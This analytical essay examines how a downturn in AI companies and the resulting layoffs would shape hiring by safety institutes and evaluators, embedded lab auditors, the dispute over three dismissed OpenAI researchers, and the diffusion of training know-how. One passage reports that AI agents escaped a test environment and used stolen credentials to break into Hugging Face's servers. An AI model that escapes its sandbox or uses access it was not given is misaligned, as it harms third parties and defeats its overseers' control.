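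The centre has staffing problems as well as money problems. In April 2026 it hired a director and dismissed him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. In October the White House was planning to take three of the centre's senior officials, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. Supporters of closer ties to the president think such ties could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that officials will soften findings that embarrass the industry.

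Researchers who want to warn the public may also wonder whether the centre would let them publish. Senator Ted Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*, asked the White House about reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its test results. A later ABC News report that the centre had stopped publishing its research was too broad. A list of publications from NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, includes draft guidance open for comment until February 2027 and an entry on a Chinese model released in August 2026. But the recent assessments of named models on that list are of Chinese models.

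American officials also cannot promise job security, one of the main attractions of public employment in a recession. *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) describes the Trump administration's plan in February 2025 to dismiss 497 probationary staff at NIST. Probationary staff are mostly recent recruits, so the plan threatened many of the people the previous administration had just hired to build up the government's AI expertise. The administration dismissed about 70 in early March, according to press reports at the time. Frazier warned that experts who had considered government work would now reconsider.

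The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position. According to the European Commission, its parent body, the office can evaluate general-purpose models, require information from the companies that make them and impose sanctions. A former lab employee there could help decide what to ask for, and a company would have to answer. In July 2026 the office was looking for specialists to build and run tests and to investigate possible breaches of the law (EU Careers, 2026).

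The EU AI Office has struggled to fill senior technical posts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that its safety unit had recruits from Google and the British institute but no head, and that the search for a lead scientific adviser was dragging on. Staffing has since grown, and most of the safety unit's 40-odd people now have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Few cybersecurity experts will know how a lab trained a model, though they can test what it does.

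Public hiring rules could also keep oversight bodies from recruiting researchers after a wave of layoffs. American agencies generally hire only citizens and have recently taken about 100 days, on average, to fill a post. Similar EU posts usually go to citizens of member states. These rules would exclude most laid-off researchers on H-1B visas, whose 60-day deadline is also shorter than the usual wait. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists other routes into the US centre, including guest-researcher arrangements. These routes may suit people who need to move quickly. Short fellowships could also support researchers until permanent posts open, much as small grants kept Soviet scientists in research, but the fellowships would cost hundreds of times as much per person.

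### What former lab staff can tell an evaluator

The British institute can test a finished model as thoroughly as it wants, but companies do not tell it how they trained their best models, The New York Times reported. Former employees of those companies can supply some of that information.

Some of her skills transfer directly to safety evaluations, which need tasks and grading programs just as reinforcement learning does. The same mistakes can ruin both. If a grading program is easy to fool, the model will appear to have a skill it lacks, and if every task is too hard, the evaluator can't tell how close the model is to succeeding. An evaluator also has to get the best performance out of a model, because a dangerous ability may appear only with the right instructions, tools and extra training. Someone who has done this at a lab will be much better at it than someone who has only used a chatbot.

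Skill at keeping thousands of chips running is much less useful to an institute that never trains a large model than to a lab that does. People who build training tasks or improve a model after its initial training would fit in most easily at such an institute, and they would need far less computing power than a new lab would.

A former employee also knows what to ask a company, such as how its model behaved before the final safety training, whether it trained the model on questions like those in the evaluation, and whether the version it uses internally is more capable than the one it submitted. She can suggest these questions without revealing any company's secrets. An outsider might think of some of them, but would find it harder to tell whether the answers were plausible.

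Confidentiality agreements limit what a researcher can share when she leaves an AI company for a safety institute. A non-compete would seldom apply to an institute that sells nothing, but she must still keep her old employer's unreleased models, training methods and internal test results secret. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter arguing that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the signatories gave few details of what had gone wrong. The agreements could explain the lack of detail, but without it readers could not judge how serious the concerns were.

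In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. This helps only if the company may have broken a law, and much of what worries safety researchers is legal. A California law in force since January 2026 goes further. If staff who handle catastrophic risks tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public, large AI developers may not punish them for it. Neither law clearly covers a conversation with a British institute or a non-profit evaluator, and neither allows a new recruit to explain her old employer's methods just because the information would be useful.

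Shares in a former employer also create a conflict of interest. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after taking the job. Anthropic was worth about $4bn at the start of 2023 and, by May 2026, was heading for a valuation of $900bn. Few people would give up a gain that large, but staff from a bankrupt lab would not have to.

### Evaluators inside the labs

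Oversight bodies can also learn frontier methods by sending their own staff into labs, without recruiting anyone from them. On 15 October 2026, in an update on independent evaluators, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff from the non-profit evaluator METR much the same access as an employee. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what they report but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

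OpenAI followed in mid-November with its first phase of embedded assessments, reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works on topics agreed in advance and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Embedding evaluators in a lab has clear advantages over hiring its former employees for learning how the lab works now. A former employee's knowledge starts to go out of date when she leaves, and her confidentiality agreement limits what she can share. With the company's permission, an embedded evaluator can see current work, question the people doing it and check their answers against internal records. Unlike hiring, this arrangement also doesn't take staff from the lab.

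But the arrangement depends on the company's consent. Bank examiners have legal authority, whereas a lab that dislikes an evaluator's report may decline to renew the agreement. A lab running out of money might decide it cannot spare engineers to answer questions, just when an outside check would be most useful. The evaluators must keep much of what they see confidential, so they can't easily teach it to a government institute or other evaluators.

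METR evaluators who have spent a year inside Anthropic will be attractive recruits because they know things that other labs would pay for, and METR cannot match those labs' salaries. Lucca and colleagues found that in banking, the flow of staff from regulators to industry was strongest in good times, so a downturn would make it easier for METR to keep these people.

### The dispute over three OpenAI researchers

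OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how disputes can arise over what lab staff may share, even with an evaluator the company invited. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed the three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

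Forlini (2026) reported Korbak's and Wang's accounts of their dismissals in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation. He said OpenAI told him, orally but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang, a programme manager, said the reason she heard was that she had opened an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it.

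Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models open to monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the group's letter said he had carefully removed sensitive details from what he shared. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. They denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information.

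OpenAI disputes this. It said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, and did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. It has not said publicly what each person did.

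Outsiders can't settle the matter from these statements. An employee might honestly help an investigator and still break a rule about what to send, and a company might enforce such a rule more strictly against people who had caused it trouble. To tell which happened, an independent reviewer would need to see the messages and know how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by other staff.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their case to end METR's work or restrict outside auditors. OpenAI has not ended METR's work; METR was among the evaluators it signed up the following month. The effect on the remaining staff is harder to observe. An embedded evaluator learns much from informal conversations, and employees may say less if they are unsure what could get them fired. A written rule on what staff may tell an approved evaluator would help both sides, because the company could enforce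 it and employees would know what they could safely say.

Two of the three had come to OpenAI from oversight work. Korbak worked at the British institute and Balesni at Apollo Research in July 2025, when they led a paper on monitoring AI models by reading their written reasoning. Their moves fit the pattern in banking, where industry draws people away from oversight in good years.

### Less leverage inside the labs

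Top researchers are scarce, which makes them hard for institutes to hire but also gives them influence over their employers. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff helped push the company from resisting regulation towards supporting bills in Illinois and California. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25m to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. At Anthropic, several employees publicly supported a colleague who had resigned and attacked the company's safety practices. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI companies had to take safety seriously to keep their best researchers.

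A crash would weaken the pressure staff can put on AI companies. Researchers with several job offers can threaten to resign over an unsafe release, but they will be more careful if other labs have stopped hiring, especially if their visas depend on their jobs. OpenAI says staff opinion does not ultimately drive its policy, and public anger and political pressure have also influenced the companies. Still, a crash that helped an institute recruit safety researchers would also reduce what those researchers could achieve by staying at their companies.

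Companies may also cut safety work early because it brings in little money directly. In March 2023, Microsoft eliminated a team that helped product designers apply its AI ethics principles, as part of 10,000 job cuts, according to press reports. It kept a separate office that sets its rules for responsible AI. Safety teams can also close during a boom. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years, but the effort ended the next year after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, NBC DFW reported.

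Neither case proves that labs usually cut safety teams first, because OpenAI was not short of money and Microsoft cut many other teams at the same time. Labs also have more reason to keep safety staff than they did in 2023, because they now have to satisfy regulators and large customers who ask about safety. If labs did cut these teams, institutes and non-profits could recruit people who needed little retraining. But outside a lab, those people could test only what companies let them see and could no longer change a model during training.

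### Who would pay the new recruits

Non-profit evaluators and research groups depend largely on donations, and many of their donors made their money in technology. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna have provided most of the money behind Coefficient Giving, the largest charitable funder of AI safety research. Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, much of which is in Anthropic shares. A crash that put researchers out of work would therefore also reduce the wealth that donors could give these groups to hire them.

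The number of people a non-profit can employ is roughly:

staff = annual budget ÷ cost per person

Suppose a group has $10m a year and each researcher costs $400,000, so it can employ 25. If a crash cuts its donations by half and the cost of a researcher by 30%, it can employ only about 18 ($5m ÷ $280,000). The group can grow only if the cost of a researcher falls by a larger percentage than its income does.

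Something similar happened in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder's charitable fund had committed about $160m in less than a year, some of it to AI safety. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of the grants. The Alignment Research Center, from which METR later split off, said it would return $1.25m it had received, because the money might belong to FTX's customers. FTX was accused of fraud at the time, and its founder has since been convicted. Without fraud, a fall in AI shares would not normally force charities to return past grants, but it would affect more donors at once.

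Donors can protect themselves by selling AI shares and buying other investments before a crash. Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 should eventually make this easier for its staff, though employees usually have to wait several months after a listing before they can sell. Non-profits that build up reserves in good years could hire during a slump, when experienced people cost less. Tax-funded institutes are less exposed to share prices, but in a recession they still compete with other government spending.

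A crash could also make politicians less willing to fund oversight. Leicht argues in *Bubble Politics* that advocates of AI regulation gained credibility by correctly predicting rapid progress. If the market fell, opponents could call those predictions hype, even if the technology kept improving. He thinks policies against catastrophic risks are especially vulnerable because they depend on the most ambitious forecasts and lack firm support in either American party. Anger at AI companies might grow, but he expects it to favour populist measures over careful ones.

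Leicht wrote before the incidents of 2026, which have made the case for oversight depend less on forecasts. Legislators can now point to the break-in at Hugging Face, as Obernolte did the same week when arguing for more money for the US centre. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to support the centre. Bank regulators gained new powers and staff after the 2008 crisis, but that crisis had shown the public the harm weak supervision could do. AI oversight bodies would be most likely to expand if the market fell soon after a serious AI accident, and least likely if investors lost money on systems that most people considered overrated but harmless.

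## How much layoffs add to what spreads anyway

A rival lab or an institute that hires a displaced researcher gains only what it would not soon have learned some other way. Without any layoffs, it could read papers, download an open-weight model, train on a competitor's outputs, steal files or work out a method itself. Layoffs could therefore speed up the spread of know-how considerably if these routes take years, but only slightly if they take three months.

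### How GPT-3 spread

OpenAI described GPT-3, then the most capable language model, in a paper in May 2020 but did not release the weights. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), by Ben Cottier of the research group Rethink Priorities, traces how other organisations came to have similar models. DeepMind had trained a larger model, Gopher, by the end of 2020 but published nothing about it for another year. Meta's OPT-175B, the first close copy whose weights outside researchers could get, came out two years after OpenAI's paper.

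Cottier concluded that a lack of computing power held other organisations back most, followed by a lack of engineers with the right experience. Someone who had worked on GPT-3 could therefore have saved an imitator with enough chips a good part of those two years. Meta later made such people less necessary by publishing the log its engineers had kept while training OPT-175B. The log records crashes, faulty machines and attempted fixes in more than 100 pages of detail that other labs could otherwise have learned only by hiring someone who was there.

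All of this happened while the industry was growing, and labs have since become much quicker at catching up.

### Catching up without hiring anyone

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained the model and hid most of the reasoning from users. In January 2025 two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, described similar models on the same day. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts DeepSeek's R1 130 days behind o1-preview. Very few of DeepSeek's researchers are likely to have worked at an American frontier lab, so they probably found most of the method themselves, helped by knowing that it could be done. They then published the method, so other labs no longer had to find it.

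Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can be quicker still. When DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to teach a 32-billion-parameter model to reason, the model solved 47% of the problems in a hard mathematics contest. The same model trained instead on answers written by R1 solved 73%. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the accusation is right, these companies got some of the benefit of Anthropic's training methods without learning the methods themselves.

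Thieves can get details that a former employee would forget. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into an internal OpenAI forum in 2023 and read staff discussions about new technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

Apart from theft, these routes mostly leave out details about training data and failed experiments. None of the 16 notable open releases reviewed in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with a full account of its training data, and distillation does not reveal which experiments failed. A displaced researcher adds most when she knows details like these.

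### How far behind open-weight models are

Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first did as well on a broad set of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. These figures grow daily until someone releases a better open model. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out in November.

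Other measures of general ability give similar results. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla estimated about 4.4 months based on the length of tasks models can finish.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the best open-weight model scores about as well as closed models did six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute found that slightly older open models were four to seven months behind, down from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. The two studies used different tests, so Barry's later figure doesn't mean that the gap has widened again.

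Public tests may overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that they lag by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and the test's questions can end up in the model's training data.

Anyone who only wants to use a model at today's level usually has to wait less than a year for an open one. A new lab could rarely build one sooner, since even Thinking Machines took well over a year. Layoffs therefore do very little to widen access to such models, unless a crash also stops companies from releasing open ones.

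Layoffs could have a larger effect on who can train the next model, but the lags are a poor guide to that. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. A researcher who had worked on those models would know things that can't be learned from any released model. The lags also already reflect ordinary hiring, such as ByteDance's recruitment of Wu Yonghui from Google, and might be longer if nobody changed jobs.

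### How quickly know-how ages

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast training methods improve. They combined the results of 38 tests into one capability score for each model, then related the score to the computing used in training:

capability = k × log(training computation) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra computing, and b is the quality of the methods, including the data. To estimate k, the researchers compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because Meta had trained the models in each generation in much the same way. The average k was 0.168. They used this to work out b for other models, and found that b rose by about 0.297 a year at the frontier. The computing needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

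On this estimate, a lab whose methods are four months behind the best needs about 1.8 times as much computing as the leader to train an equally good model (6^(4/12) ≈ 1.8). A recruit who brought it the newest methods could cut its training bill by about 45%, or $45m on a $100m run.

But the advantage is temporary. The lab would have had those methods four months later anyway, and if the recruit had spent those months looking for work, she might have nothing new to tell it, though her general skills would stay useful for longer.

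The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues got results ranging from no improvement to 50-fold a year, depending on which Llama generation they used. At 50-fold, a four-month lead in methods would cut the bill by 73%, and with no improvement it would save nothing. A lab's lag in capability can also differ from its lag in methods. A Chinese lab that comes within three months of the leaders with far fewer chips may already have methods as good as theirs, and so have less to learn from their former staff.

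Anthropic has recently given outsiders more reason to think that methods matter. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, according to Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). That limit is about 2.6 times what Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model, and would cost roughly $160m at $2 per chip-hour. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms, and that progress could speed up as AI does more of the research (凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)).

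If McCandlish is right, a frontier lab's methods are more valuable to a poorer rival than most people thought, because more companies could afford to use them. In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) calls this bad news for plans to slow the spread of AI by monitoring large clusters of chips. A reply to the post notes that Anthropic was describing most of its models, so the best ones may have taken more computing power. McCandlish also said computing power remains an important basis for research. If AI does speed up research, each secret will go out of date sooner.

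Anthropic still guards its methods closely. It let METR study how much AI was speeding up its research, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions suggest that Anthropic didn't expect its rivals to learn the same things soon anyway, though it may simply have been cautious.

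### Whether AI can replace a recruit's judgement

Displaced researchers bring, among other things, judgement about which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. AI models now have some of this judgement too. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight research problems, such as choosing training data or improving an existing model, and at least two of 24 human experts attempted each problem. Every attempt could use one chip for up to 40 hours. The models and experts only described the experiments, and a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code, so coding skill made no difference.

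The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert on each problem (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, ignoring how much computing they used, has doubled about every 15 months.

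Anyone can pay to use Opus 5.5, so a new lab no longer has to hire an experienced researcher to plan small experiments well. But the test was easier than frontier research in that its problems fit on one chip and a program scored each solution quickly and clearly. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from an earlier Claude model on four of the problems, its efficiency fell by half, although four problems are too few to be sure of the effect. The strongest humans repeated runs to check whether an improvement was luck, but another model, Fable 5.1, rarely did.

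TasteVal also gave the models problems to work on, but much of a senior researcher's value is in choosing good problems. Models seem weaker at choosing them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5 preferred the same proposal as experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human and 50% by chance. This measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which projects will succeed.

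TasteVal provides no evidence on whether people still have an advantage over models in inventing new methods. Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new idea in 540 of the models' submissions or in the experts' submissions.

Even a model with excellent judgement doesn't come with its developer's records of failed experiments. As AI makes good judgement easier to get, a recruit's secrets may become a larger part of her value. AI could also let her do more with what she remembers. An engineer who knows how her old team's monitoring software worked could have AI agents write a new version in days, whereas she might once have needed several former colleagues to help.

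A newcomer would still get less from AI researchers than a large lab does. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, reports that METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. He thinks the true share is under half, because a lab whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments. In the model he uses, research progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, so a lab that can add AI researchers but not chips falls behind one that can add both.

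### A worked example

A simple calculation can show when layoffs make a difference. Its inputs are assumptions, not estimates.

Suppose 100 people at a lab know the same secret, such as its data mixture, and each independently has a 2% chance of joining a particular rival within a year. The rival learns the secret if at least one of them joins:

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

Now suppose the rival wants a skill that requires at least five members of a particular ten-person team. The chance of getting exactly k of them is C(10,k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(10−k), where C(10,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from ten. Adding this up for k from 5 to 10 gives about 0.0000007, or less than one in a million.

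| Each person's chance of joining the rival | Rival gets the secret | Rival gets the team's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 39% | Less than 1 in a billion |
| 2% | 87% | About 1 in 1.3 million |
| 5% | 99% | About 1 in 16,000 |
| 10% | Almost 100% | About 1 in 600 |

If layoffs raised each person's chance of leaving from 0.5% to 2%, the secret would be more than twice as likely to reach the rival. If that chance were already 5%, layoffs could add almost nothing, because the rival would nearly always have the secret already. Layoffs therefore spread the most secrets from labs whose staff otherwise seldom leave. At any of these rates, layoffs hardly change the rival's chance of gaining the team's skill, unless the rival hires the team together in an acqui-hire.

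These figures leave out the chance that the secret becomes public during the year. Suppose a paper will reveal it after m months, and people are equally likely to move at any time. The chance that the rival gets it first is then 1 − 0.98^(100 × m ÷ 12). The rival's average head start, in days, is the sum of the chances that it already knows the secret on each day before publication. This average counts the head start as zero when nobody joins in time.

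| Secret becomes public after | Rival gets it first: ordinary year (0.5%) | Rival gets it first: after layoffs (2%) | Average head start: ordinary year | Average head start: after layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12% | 40% | 5 days | 20 days |
| 6 months | 22% | 64% | 21 days | 68 days |
| 12 months | 39% | 87% | 78 days | 208 days |

On average, layoffs get a secret to the rival about two weeks sooner if it would otherwise last three months, and more than four months sooner if it would otherwise last a year. The most important secrets to protect in a shakeout would therefore be those that other labs are unlikely to find or publish soon, such as a long record of failed experiments.

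The same calculation works for an evaluator, which pays less. If each of the 100 people has only a 0.2% chance of joining, it has an 18% chance of hiring at least one. But an evaluator usually needs general skill at testing models rather than a particular lab's secret, and perhaps 1,000 people across the industry have that skill. If each of them also has a 0.2% chance of joining, the chance of hiring at least one is 1 − 0.998^1000, or 86%.

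The example's least realistic assumption is that people move independently. Colleagues follow each other to new jobs, which makes a rival more likely to get a team's skill but less likely to learn a widely known secret. If the team of ten had a 2% chance of moving to the rival together and otherwise none of them went, the rival would be about 27,000 times as likely to get the team's skill as it would be if they moved independently. If the 100 people who knew the secret belonged to ten such teams, the rival's chance of learning it would fall from 87% to 18%, because it would have only ten chances instead of 100.

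AI could also reduce the number of people a rival needs. If two members of the team could rebuild its skill with the help of AI agents, the rival's chance of getting enough members would rise from less than one in a million to 1.6%, even if members moved independently.

The example also covers only one rival. If ten rivals each had a 2% chance of hiring any given person, at least one of them would almost certainly learn the secret. But the example assumes that every recruit tells her new employer what she knows and that the employer believes her. Some recruits will keep their promises of confidentiality, and a lab may ignore good advice that contradicts its own experience.

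It also doesn't account for how useful a secret is to the lab that gets it. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little, or even do harm, in small training runs and are useful only in large ones. In his made-up example, a method saves less than a tenth of the computing in a small run but three-quarters in one 100,000 times as large. A small lab that learned such a secret might test it, see no benefit and drop it.
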